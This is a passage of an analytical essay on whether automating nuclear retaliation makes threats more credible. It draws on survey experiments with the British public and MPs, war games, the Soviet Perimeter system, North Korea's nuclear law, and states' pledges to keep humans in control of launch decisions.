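In the scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025 with Russia holding large parts of the east, Putin is still in power, and Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member. Russia has a large nuclear stockpile. Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia and has its own nuclear weapons, so its people and legislators are plausible targets for a Russian threat.

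The researchers wrote three versions of that threat.

| Version | What Putin announces | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | NATO must not fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, and Russia's radar and satellites could detect it if NATO did | Not stated |
| Explicit, human-controlled | At the first sign of such an attack, Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries | Putin |
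| Explicit, automated | The same, but artificial intelligence will launch the weapon automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft | A computer |

In both explicit versions, respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order to his forces. In the automated version, the agencies had confirmed that the launch system was on.

Unlike Perimeter, this hypothetical machine would back a threat that an adversary has good reason to doubt, and it would fire while Putin was still alive and could regret it. By Schelling's argument, it should make the threat much more credible.

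Schwartz and Horowitz ran three surveys and registered their hypotheses before seeing the answers. In September 2023 they recruited 800 British citizens through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity. Everyone read the ambiguous threat and answered questions about it. Half then read the human-controlled version and half the automated one, and everyone answered again.

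In February 2024 the researchers repeated the survey with about 1,060 people. They dropped the sentences that named Putin or a computer as the final decision-maker, because a real system might well include an override. This made the two explicit threats more alike, so any difference between them should have been harder to find.

That October, the polling company YouGov used the softer wording in a survey of 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Because the sample was so small, the researchers had each MP read all three versions, with the two explicit ones in random order. The sample resembled the House of Commons fairly well. Labour members made up 67% of the sample and 61% of the House, and the Conservative share was almost the same in both.

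The surveys measured credibility by having respondents estimate the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft. They measured effectiveness by having respondents rate, on a seven-point scale, their support for or opposition to Britain taking part in those attacks.

### What the public and the MPs answered

In the 2023 survey, people who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read the human-controlled one. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would appear in fewer than 1 in 1,000 surveys. The 95% confidence interval is therefore no wider than about 5 to 20 points, assuming a standard two-sided test. The 2024 survey also found that automation made the threat more credible, despite the softer wording.

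Automation had a less consistent effect on the British public's willingness to give in. In 2023, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the human-controlled version, and the difference across the whole response scale was statistically significant. In 2024 the difference was in the same direction but not significant. The evidence that automation makes the public more willing to give in therefore comes mainly from the 2023 survey, which used stronger wording.

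The MPs showed the opposite pattern. These averages come from the preprint by Schwartz and Horowitz:

| MPs' average answer | Ambiguous | Explicit, human-controlled | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to British attacks, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use if NATO holds back | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

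MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support attacking Russian forces when a machine controlled the response, a net change of about ten people out of 117. The p-value of about .02 implies an interval of very roughly 1 to 17 points, so the true effect could be trivial or larger than any effect found among the public. But the MPs' estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose by only about half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

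The small sample doesn't explain why the MPs' estimates barely moved. The same survey detected a rise of 3.6 points when Putin's threat went from ambiguous to explicit and human-controlled, so it would very probably have detected a rise of 12 points. Policymakers' views on whether other states' threats are credible aren't always fixed, either. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) summarises an experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States, in which favourable public opinion made nuclear threats by third parties seem more credible.

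The nine-point figure also depends on how support is measured. When Schwartz and Horowitz counted MPs as either supporting the attacks or not, support fell by 13.3 points between the ambiguous threat and the automated one. Automation accounts for about nine of those points, or two-thirds. On the full seven-point scale, opposition rose by 0.56 between the same two threats, and automation accounts for only 0.18 of that, or one-third. The rest came from making the nuclear threat explicit. Automation's share is larger in the count, presumably because automation happened to move some wavering MPs from supporting the attacks to not supporting them.

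Among the public, too, much of the effect came from making the threat explicit. In 2023, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% after the ambiguous threat to 56% after an explicit one, and support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54% to 45%. A government that wants to frighten its adversary can therefore get much of the effect with an explicit threat, without changing its launch system.

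### Why MPs might give way to a threat they don't find more believable

A commitment device is supposed to work by convincing the target that the threatener will carry out the threat. The MPs became more willing to back down, but no more convinced that the threat would be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations.

Uncertainty could make MPs more cautious about a machine than about a human, even if they estimate the same chance of nuclear use for both. They may be much less sure of the estimate for the machine, which is new and cannot be bargained with. But this is a reason for more caution only if they give extra weight to the worst case. Otherwise, an MP who thinks the chance could be anything from 10% to 68%, with an average of 39%, faces the same expected loss as one who is certain it is 39%. Many people do give the worst case extra weight, and it would be natural to do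 so when considering nuclear war.

The other explanation is political cover. An MP who wants to stay out of the war might justify that to voters more easily by pointing to an unprecedented machine. Moscow would still get what it wanted, but the MP would have used the machine as an excuse rather than been frightened by it.

Another possible explanation is that the survey asked about the use of "at least one" weapon. The answers would not show if an MP thought a machine was no more likely to fire the first weapon but much harder to stop afterwards. Chance is also a possible explanation. The researchers compared the automated and human-controlled threats on several outcomes, and a p-value of .02 on one of them is decent but not overwhelming evidence.

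### The danger of complying

The surveys also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO did not cross Putin's line. In 2023 automation raised the public's estimate by more than 13 points, but among the MPs it made no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers may have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do before it switched on such a system.

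They also suggest that fear of an accident could help the threatener, because the target may back down to avoid one. Their figures cast some doubt on this. A target deciding whether to defy a threat should compare the danger of defying it with the danger of complying. Automation raised the public's estimate of the danger by 12.3 points if NATO defied the threat and by more than 13 points if it complied, so defiance did not seem more dangerous relative to compliance.

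The MPs' average estimates give the same result. With Putin in control, they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% if NATO attacked and 26.3% if it held back, a difference of about 12 percentage points. With a computer in control, the figures were 39.1% and 28.2%, a difference of about 11 points. The change is too small to mean anything by itself, but it gives no sign that automation increased the risk MPs thought an attack would add.

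Schelling's black box avoids this problem because its owner promises to stop it once the adversary complies. In the survey scenario, Putin makes no such offer. A real leader who wanted to exploit the fear of accidents would have to make one, and would therefore need an off-switch. The adversary would then have a reason to think the leader might use it during the crisis.

### What the threat costs the threatener

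In the 2023 survey, explicit nuclear threats made the British public more hostile than the ambiguous threat did. People saw Russia as more of a threat, were more supportive of spending significantly more on defence, and were less supportive of giving up Britain's nuclear weapons.

Contrary to what Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted, automation did not add significantly to any of these costs. They think there was little room left for it to do so, since any open nuclear threat already produced strong reactions. (They did not put these questions to the MPs, because YouGov limited the number they could ask.)

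The harm a state suffers from automating its threats therefore depends on what it would otherwise have done. A government that already makes open nuclear threats would do little more damage to foreign opinion of it by handing them to a machine, but one that usually hints would also face the backlash against explicit threats. Schwartz and Horowitz think hinting may be the more realistic starting point, because leaders tend to avoid explicit threats. The harm would also come late, because NATO would need years to turn larger budgets into weapons, while Russia would get any benefit during the crisis.

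### How far the results apply to a real crisis

The scenario stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the machine's existence, so respondents did not have to decide whether it was real. A real government would have to decide, knowing that Russia had reason to bluff. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists things that might make the claim believable, including an autocrat's known distrust of his own officers, a public statement that puts his reputation at stake, and evidence from spies or intercepted messages.

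They also write that their results suggest a target need not be certain the machine exists, and that a reasonable chance might be enough. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't show it, since no participant read a version in which the intelligence agencies were unsure. If the effect shrinks in proportion to belief, a target that thought the claim had a one-in-four chance of being true would raise its estimate of nuclear use by about three points instead of 12.3.

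The automated version also differed from the human-controlled one in ways other than who decides. In the automated version, Putin made a second public announcement, his engineers switched something on, and the text mentioned artificial intelligence, which many people find alarming in itself. Any of these could have changed people's answers. A fourth version, in which Putin had told a general to fire without asking him again, would help show whether people were reacting to the machine or to Putin giving up the decision.

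Respondents faced no consequences for their answers. After the explicit threats, more than half of the public thought that crossing Putin's line would probably lead to nuclear use, yet between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's treaty obligation to Estonia and to respondents who thought Russia was bluffing. Some respondents may also have given a high number without thinking hard about a nuclear explosion in Britain. Ministers in a real crisis would have allies to consult, secret briefings and a strong personal interest in being right.

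The MPs are the best available stand-ins for those ministers, although most are not nuclear experts. Elites usually respond to survey experiments much as the public does. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments, in which the effects on the two groups had the same direction more than 98% of the time and a similar size almost 90% of the time. Automation's effect on credibility appears to be an exception in size, so the 12.3-point effect among the public may not be a reliable guide to how governments would react.

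Russia is also a special case because it inherited Perimeter and has made nuclear threats over Ukraine, so British respondents may find a Russian launch computer easier to imagine than an American or Chinese one. The surveys don't test an American threat on behalf of Taiwan or a Chinese threat against American intervention there, and they don't sample the officials in Beijing and Washington who would have to believe those threats.

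Schwartz and Horowitz themselves call the effects "meaningful but modest" and automation "far from a panacea for coercion". That seems right.

### Whether a leader would want the machine

The surveys show how targets react, but not whether a leader would choose the system. Even if automated threats often succeed, they may not be worth making, because the machine also fires when a threat fails.

Suppose that a Russian leader gains 10 if NATO stays out of Estonia, gets 0 if NATO intervenes and he quietly drops his threat, and loses 100 in a nuclear war. Suppose that he is bluffing and that NATO stays out 40% of the time. The bluff is worth 40% × 10 = +4 to him. Now he hands the threat to a machine, and the chance that NATO stays out rises by nine points, the change in support found among the MPs. The threat is then worth

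49% × 10 − 51% × 100 = −46.1

to him. The machine has made his threat more effective and left him far worse off. It would beat the bluff only if NATO stayed out about 95% of the time.

These figures are invented, and a nine-point difference in support among MPs may not change the chance that an alliance goes to war by nine points. A government with a comfortable majority for fighting might fight either way. But the exact numbers don't affect the result that a device that can't be called off is worth using only if the target almost always gives in.

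The leader could instead use a machine that fires only some of the time, as Schelling's box did. With the numbers above, he would benefit on balance if the machine had less than about a 1.8% chance of firing when NATO intervened. But the survey respondents were reacting to a machine that was supposed to fire every time, and a 1.8% risk would presumably frighten them less.

The other change is to make the leader more desperate. If dropping the threat meant a loss of 90 for the leader, almost as bad as a nuclear war, the bluff would be worth 40% × 10 − 60% × 90 = −50, and the machine would be slightly better at −46.1. A dictator who expected to lose his office and his life after a failed war might rate the loss that highly. Schwartz and Horowitz include a worsening position on the battlefield among several reasons why a state might automate, though they think most leaders are unlikely to do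 so. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch to a machine, partly because there is so little data on nuclear war to train one with.

### What players did when their command systems were vulnerable

Unlike the surveys, war games can test how players choose to command their own forces. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same crisis with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

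Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. A neighbour of equal strength, Other State, stirs up a revolt in a border region, declares the region its own, and vows to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In a later, more violent scenario, Other State invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. The teams discussed each scenario and wrote a response plan. No opposing team replied to their moves, so the researchers could compare the plans directly.

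The researchers randomly varied only what each team knew about cyberattacks on nuclear command. Some teams learned that they could probably cut off Other State's ability to launch. Others learned that Other State could probably cut off theirs, and that nobody knew how to fix the weakness. A third group learned both, and a control group learned neither.

The vulnerable teams did not rush to fire first. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the more violent one, 9% of teams did, and all of those teams could attack Other State's command system. Among players on vulnerable teams that could not, 60% said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons in the milder scenario, and 48% said so in the more violent one.

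But many vulnerable teams changed how they would launch. Schneider and colleagues found that some teams planned to give launch authority to lower commanders or even automate it. One team wrote that it would disable part of its command system to bring it to "an autonomous level". Another would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces" and point out to Other State that striking first would get its own people killed.

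These players were mainly trying to secure their ability to retaliate. By chance, they had a weakness in their command system, so they looked for a way to launch without that system. Their motive was the same as the one behind Perimeter, and it supports the prediction that states will automate when they fear being cut off from their weapons. Unlike the Soviet leaders, however, the players in several plans also used the new arrangement as a signal, meant to make Other State less confident that a cyberattack would save it from retaliation.

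One team came especially close to building a commitment device. It planned to let lower commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to "inform Other State of this". An adversary might well doubt that a cabinet would start a nuclear war over a cyberattack. The team tried to remove that doubt by giving the decision to officers with orders to retaliate and telling the adversary it had done so. Because the plan relied on people rather than a machine, it was a form of predelegation, like Eisenhower's instructions, except that his were secret.

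The game probably makes automation look easier than it is. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the weakness was extreme, because a real cyberattack could hardly do so much unless the victim's command system was highly centralised and had very few backups. Teams could automate their forces by writing a sentence, without having to build the system, persuade generals to accept it, or live with it through years of false alarms. Both scenarios together took about three hours, and no team found out whether its signal had worked.

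*Cyber operations and nuclear stability*, a theoretical article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that highly centralised command nodes can also create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A computer that controlled the whole arsenal would be such a node. A team that automated to escape one weak point could therefore create another, and its adversary would know to target it.

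The game also provides little evidence on whether teams would automate to convince an opponent of their resolve, because the researchers varied whether a team could retaliate, not whether Other State believed it would want to. To test that motive, researchers would give a team secure forces and a distant ally to protect, let its opponent openly doubt its threat, and then offer the team a launch computer with a known rate of false alarms. Another team would play the opponent, with no guarantee that the computer was real.

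Specialists have asked for more war games. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and other funders to support experimental games on how artificial intelligence affects people who make nuclear decisions. It also mentions a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on integrating AI into nuclear command. In simulated nuclear crises run by researchers at King's College, language models playing the leaders readily made nuclear threats, according to Computer Weekly, but this does not test whether human leaders would give a machine the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO to practise its response to an automated threat. The players in such a game would again be receiving the threat rather than making it, but they could at least debate whether the machine exists.

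## Why states mostly promise human control

The British surveys suggest that a nuclear threat works slightly better when it is automated. A government that wanted this advantage would avoid promising that people will always decide, yet several have made that promise. Britain and France adopted versions of the American pledge later in 2022, Vaddi told ChinaTalk, and China affirmed human control in 2024. Russia has made no such statement, and North Korea has a law that threatens an automatic nuclear strike.

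A government can decide not to build an automatic launch system without promising other governments that people will stay in control, so the decision and the promise need separate explanations. It might not build the system because adversaries already believe the threat the system would back, because its leaders won't give up the launch decision, or because adversaries wouldn't believe in the system anyway. It might promise human control to reassure allies and the public, to put pressure on rivals, or because it gives up nothing by making a promise nobody can check.

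### Threats that adversaries already believe

If an attacker already puts the chance of retaliation at 80%, automation that raises it to 99% adds little deterrence. If this is why states promise human control, the states most willing to promise it should be those that mainly threaten to retaliate for a nuclear attack on themselves, while states whose threats are open to doubt should be more reluctant.

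China fits the explanation that states promise human control because they are confident their threats are already credible. Its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first leaves retaliation as its only nuclear threat, and for decades it assumed that the mere possibility of retaliation would deter an attack. The United States fits this explanation badly. It has many distant allies to protect, and de Gaulle's doubt that it would risk New York to defend Paris still applies. Yet it has made the broadest promise of human control of the three states, so confidence in its own threats can't be the whole reason.

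The explanation also assumes that whoever survives an attack would want to retaliate. Most attackers would expect this of the survivors of a nuclear strike. But suppose a few conventional missiles killed a dictator and his closest aides and left the rest of the country intact. The generals who inherited the arsenal would gain nothing from a nuclear strike that got them and their families killed, and the attacker could count on their restraint. A threat to defend the homeland can then be as doubtful as a threat to defend an ally.

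### Control and false alarms

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that political leaders dislike giving up personal control over crucial decisions. If this dislike outweighs other considerations, leaders would refuse automation even where it would help them, and any who built part of an automated system would keep the power to switch it on.

*Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) describes a Soviet memorandum in which Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's department for the defence industry, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had received too little attention. Under the proposal, Soviet leaders would have switched the command system to automatic when nuclear war seemed imminent, and would have officially informed the adversary.

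The plan to tell the adversary is the clearest evidence of a commitment motive in the Soviet record, though none of the retired officers interviewed in the 1990s had mentioned it. It weakens the case that Soviet planners thought only about surviving an attack. But the machine would still have waited for signs of a nuclear attack, so it would have reinforced the threat to retaliate, which Americans doubted least, and the leadership did not adopt the proposal. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, reads the memorandum as proof that the Soviet Union was not running the system automatically at the time.

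An incident from the 1970s suggests that an automatic system could have removed a human check on mistakes. Before Soviet forces could receive a launch order, the leadership had to issue a "preliminary command" that allowed the order to get through. The headquarters of the rocket forces once sent this command by mistake. According to Podvig, who cites a book by Yarynich, only one missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. An automatic system would presumably have acted on the command, as that division did. No missile would have launched without confirmation of an attack, but in automatic mode the sensors would have been the only safeguard left.

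Newer technology fails too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the flight-control software behind the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX and the automated trading that contributed to the 2010 stock market "flash crash". They add that a launch system based on machine learning would be harder to understand than one that follows fixed rules.

The earlier example, in which a 9% chance of punishment was enough to deter an attacker, can be extended to cover this risk. Let *c* be the yearly chance of an attack that only a machine would deter, *A* the state's loss from that attack, *W* its loss from a nuclear war started by mistake, and *m* the yearly chance that the machine launches by mistake. If the machine deters every such attack, it is worth having only if

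*m* × *W* < *c* × *A*, or *m* < *c* × *A* / *W*.

Suppose an adversary wants to seize a state's ally about once in 20 years, so *c* is 5%. The adversary thinks there is only a 5% chance of punishment, below the 9% needed to deter it, and the state would in fact back down. If losing the ally does the state 10 units of harm and a mistaken nuclear war does 100, the machine reduces expected harm only if its chance of launching by mistake is below 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years. If the chance is actually 1% a year, the machine does twice as much expected harm as it prevents, and the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 20 years is about 18%.

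In the case of ordinary retaliation, the attacker is already deterred, so *c* is close to zero and almost any risk of a mistake is too much. A decapitation strike, however, could harm the state about as much as a mistaken war. If *A* and *W* are equal, the machine is worth having whenever a mistaken launch is less likely than a decapitation strike that only the machine would deter. A state that thinks such a strike fairly likely could reasonably accept a machine that would be reckless to use for protecting an ally.

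All these figures are invented, and no government has published a failure rate for an automatic launch system. The formula also assumes that the machine is on all year, which the Soviet proposal avoided. Suppose the state switches the machine on for only two weeks during a crisis over the ally, and that false alarms are 50 times as likely as usual because both sides' forces are on the move. A risk of 1% a year then becomes about 1.9% for those two weeks, an expected loss of 1.9. That is less than the loss of 10 from losing the ally, so the machine looks worthwhile.

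Automating a threat is worthwhile only if the adversary almost certainly gives way, because the machine would fire if the adversary attacked anyway. A chance of more than about 8% of that happening would cancel the benefit. False alarms are a strong argument against leaving such a machine on permanently, but the stronger argument against one reserved for a crisis is that the adversary may attack because it thinks the threat is a bluff.

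Leaders also don't always insist on deciding for themselves. Eisenhower gave commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, and a dictator who distrusts his officers may prefer to rely on a machine.

### Software that nobody can inspect

Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that a state would show anyone the source code of an automatic system, so a state that really had one would look much like a state that was bluffing. A state that wanted to commit itself would do better with something the adversary can see, such as the troops NATO stations in Estonia.

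It is hard to prove that such a machine exists, but nuclear punishment is so severe that a small chance of it may be enough to deter an attacker. Suppose an attacker puts the chance of punishment at 5% if people decide and 90% if a machine does. If a 9% chance is enough to deter the attacker, the machine's owner only has to convince the attacker that there is about a 5% chance the machine exists.

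Real targets may not reason this way, since the British MPs found the automated threat hardly more believable even when told that the machine existed.

The difficulty of verifying software is also a poor reason for a state to promise human control. A state that can't prove it has automated its weapons can still hint that it has, which is easy and might frighten an adversary. If verification were the main problem, we would expect states to bluff or stay vague. Washington and Beijing have instead given up most of the value of such a hint by promising human control.

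### Reassuring allies and pressing rivals

A government that promised to let a machine start a nuclear war would frighten others besides its adversary. Its allies might be drawn into a war that nobody had chosen, and its own voters might object. Secretary of State Dulles had a similar worry about Eisenhower's instructions. If such alarm holds states back, those that depend most on allies and elections should be the first to promise human control, and the United States, Britain and France were the first to do so.

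The surveys offer only partial support, because automation did not significantly increase the hostility that open nuclear threats caused. However, respondents were judging an enemy that had already threatened their country. The surveys did not measure how they would react to an American launch computer that could draw Britain into a war, which is the reaction Washington would have to fear.

A promise can also put diplomatic pressure on rivals. The United States has forces that can survive a first strike, so it gives up little by ruling out an automatic launch, while a rival that refuses to do the same looks dangerous. When the United States asked China and Russia to match its promise in May 2024, Paul Dean, an American arms control official, called human control a norm of responsible behaviour, Asia Financial reported. Vaddi recalls that American officials worked for a couple of years to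 get a promise from China. He would not call the result an agreement, but he considers it a success that both sides' summaries included the same sentence.

It is less clear that pressure was the original purpose. McGuire, who proposed the idea inside the government, remembers that it slipped into the 2022 review almost because the Pentagon had bigger concerns. Officials may have adopted the sentence for other reasons and found a diplomatic use for it later.

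China also promised human control before Russia did, whereas the pressure explanation predicts the reverse. Russia has thousands more warheads than China and keeps many on mobile launchers and submarines, so it should have given up less by making the promise.

In March 2025 the head of Strategic Command repeated the American promise word for word, although Russia had not responded to it. If the promise were mainly meant to influence rivals, Washington might have dropped or weakened it by then. The repetition is slight evidence that the promise is meant to reassure, but a government may also keep old wording because nobody has asked to change it.

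### Promises that cost nothing

The most sceptical explanation is that the pledges are cheap talk, meaning statements a government can make just as easily whether or not they are true. Nobody has defined human control or agreed to inspections, so a state could sign a pledge and then automate anyway. If this is right, the pledges should be vaguely worded, and states should keep automating the steps that the wording leaves out.

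The statement the United States and China made in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both countries keep exploring artificial intelligence in other parts of nuclear command. Podvig thinks the worrying automation is in those other parts, specifically in how the United States and Russia assess early warnings and how Russia decides to issue the preliminary command. He argues that machines already do much of this work, and that keeping people in the loop may not matter if they respond mechanically to what the machines show them.

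That is a good reason to doubt that the pledges make nuclear war less likely. It is much less relevant to whether threats are credible, because secret automation may ensure retaliation but can't signal resolve to an adversary who doesn't know about it.

Russia did not make the promise in 2024, which suggests that it saw some disadvantage in doing so or wanted something in exchange. If the promise had no consequences, a government willing to lie would have made it and enjoyed the praise.

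### North Korea's automatic clause

North Korea's parliament adopted its current nuclear law on 8 September 2022, replacing one from 2013, according to APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) quotes an unusual provision that if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command of the nuclear forces, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". The law otherwise leaves the decision to Kim Jong Un alone.

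This clause comes closer to a commitment device than anything in published American, Russian or Chinese doctrine. Davenport sees it as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike by convincing adversaries that such a strike would not disable the arsenal. North Korea's state news agency published the clause. Its trigger is much broader than Perimeter's, which required signs of nuclear explosions. A conventional attack on Kim's headquarters would trigger it, and a cyberattack might too.

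Nothing public shows that a machine would make the decision, however. "Automatically" can describe what a computer does, or what officers do when they have standing orders and need no new ones. The second meaning fits the rest of the clause better. People can follow a plan decided in advance, and somebody has to judge whether an attack has put the command system "in danger", a phrase too loose for a set of sensors. (Khrushchev's rockets were also going to fly "automatically".)

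Specialists mostly read North Korea's nuclear law as leaving launch decisions to people. Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons analyst, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim died, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* reported other analysts' warnings that a catastrophic mistake would become more likely if Kim delegated launch authority to lower commanders. Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, writes that North Korean exercises show proficiency in authenticating orders. Units that practise this are probably preparing to take orders from people, though a machine could also send an authenticated order.

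In May 2026 news outlets covered the clause again, as if it were new. The *Telegraph* reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require an automatic nuclear strike if a foreign enemy killed Kim, according to Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response*. The story spread widely, and appeared in *Russia's Automatic Nuclear Launch System Draws Scrutiny* (2026) on Political Bytes, a self-described "AI-Powered Newsroom".

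These reports appear to confuse North Korea's 2026 constitution with its nuclear policy law. They quote the supposed amendment as Article 3 of the nuclear policy law, in nearly the same words that North Korea published in 2022. Article 3 of the 2026 constitution is about citizenship, according to Pyongyang Examiner's translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)* (2026).

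North Korea's constitution did change in March 2026, but in a different way. Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) compares the old and new texts. The 2023 version gave Kim command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. The new Article 89 explicitly gives him command of the nuclear forces and adds that he "may also delegate authority" over their use to the state's nuclear command organisation. This permits predelegation but does not require it. South Korean lawmakers briefed by their intelligence service also described a change in Kim's authority over nuclear weapons, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIS*.

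Specialists disagree about how new this is. The Institute for the Study of War calls it the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues that the article probably just made existing plans public, since the 2022 law already implied them. They could both be right, because a plan to strike after Kim has lost control always needed somebody to carry it out, even if North Korea had never mentioned delegation before.

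North Korea was slow to publicize Article 89. South Korea released the text in May, but North Korea did not put it online until November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). Its constitution had been offline since March 2024 (Cole, 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*). If North Korea had mainly wanted to frighten Washington with the new article, it would have published the text at once, as it did with the 2022 law.

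North Korea's motive is easier to identify than its mechanism. South Korea openly plans precision strikes on North Korean missiles and leaders in a war. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul quoted by Financial Express, said the American and Israeli attacks that killed much of Iran's leadership were "the wake-up call". The Institute for the Study of War says North Korea is spreading its weapons across more launchers, and that mobile units hiding in remote areas could lose contact with Kim.

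The clause may also address the will to retaliate, not just the ability. If Kim died in a conventional strike, his generals would have to choose between a nuclear war they would probably not survive and a settlement. Standing orders make them more likely to choose war, and publishing the orders lets an attacker know this. Lankov expects the officers to obey because they regard any foreign strike as a threat to their existence. If he is right, the orders add little to their resolve, but if he is wrong, the orders work only if the generals obey them, whereas a machine would not have to be persuaded.

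North Korea is the only one of the four states to promise automatic retaliation in law, and even there Kim seems to have left the decision to people. Han estimates that he commands perhaps 60 to 100 weapons, and he has few allies who might be alarmed. The United States and South Korea called the law "escalatory and destabilizing" after it passed, but he was used to such criticism. He also offered no proof of how the threat would work, which suggests he did not think an adversary needed to be certain.

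### Why Russia has been slower

Fear of a decapitation strike alone can't explain why Russia has been slower than the United States and China to promise human control. China's leaders have reason to fear such a strike too, and their arsenal is much smaller. Russia differs in having a known command system designed to work after its leaders are dead, and in talking about it.

General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty, according to Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*. In 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, invoked it in a warning to Russia's adversaries. Such remarks would be slightly less frightening if Russia promised that people would always decide, because they leave that question open. This is the best argument that Russia avoids making the promise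 in order to preserve a threat. But a vague reminder of an old system is much weaker than a commitment.

Russia may also be hiding more automation than it hints at. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who led work on new control equipment for Perimeter in the mid-2000s, has written that Russia can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky, an opponent of the Kremlin, explains that only the automatic mode can run without a further human decision once the leaders have activated it.

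Podvig doubts that this is new. He writes that the system could already work automatically in the 1980s, although the Soviet Union did not use it that way. The Cold War witnesses may contradict one another partly because some were describing what the equipment could do and others what their commanders allowed. Podvig also sees little difference between an automatic circuit and an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on.

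The difference matters for a pledge, though, because Russia could easily affirm the Lima sentence if it used only the automated mode, while the automatic mode would raise questions about what counts as the human decision. Russia may have stayed silent just to avoid those questions, whichever mode it intended to use.

Russia may simply have lacked a diplomatic reason or occasion to make the promise. Washington made its request in 2024, during the war in Ukraine, when Moscow had little reason to do it a favour. China agreed to its statement at a meeting between presidents, when both sides were trying to repair relations. Russia had no such occasion until Shenzhen in November 2026, where the final declaration left out artificial intelligence. ChinaTalk's introduction to its interview claims that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Even if Russia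 needs a command system that can survive an attack, that need may not have decided its diplomacy.

### Which explanations fit

| Explanation | Where it fits | Where it has trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries already believe the threat | China, and American retaliation for an attack on itself | American promises to allies; Kim's doubt about what would follow his death |
| Leaders keep the decision and fear mistakes | All four states, as far as outsiders can see | Explains the lack of a machine better than the promise |
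| Nobody can verify the machine | The lack of any demonstrated system | Predicts hints and bluffs, which only Russia and North Korea seem to favour |
| Automation alarms allies and publics | The United States, Britain and France | The surveys found little extra backlash against automation |
| A pledge presses rivals at little cost | American diplomacy towards China | China agreed before Russia, with weaker forces |
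| The pledge is cheap talk | The vague Lima wording | Russia's silence |

Only the explanation that leaders want to keep control fits every case. Soviet leaders would have had to activate Perimeter, Eisenhower limited what his commanders could do, China's orders come from the top, and Kim "may" delegate but doesn't have to. But this explanation fits easily, because almost any leader who hasn't built a doomsday machine can be said to value control. A leader who gave up his own control while he was alive and able to communicate would be evidence against it, but there is no known case of that.

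The wish for control doesn't explain why only some of these leaders made a public promise. The United States could have made its promise to reassure allies, to put pressure on rivals, or both. It had reason to do both at the time, so the evidence doesn't yet show how much each motive mattered. Without inspections, outsiders also can't tell whether a pledge is sincere.

Russia's reasons may be the easiest to test, because Moscow could still answer the American request. If it accepted the Lima sentence in return for something unrelated, it had probably stayed silent to bargain. If it insisted on an exception for when its leaders were dead, it was probably protecting Perimeter. If it refused and warned that a machine might act against the wishes of living leaders, that would be the first good evidence of automation meant to make a doubtful threat credible.
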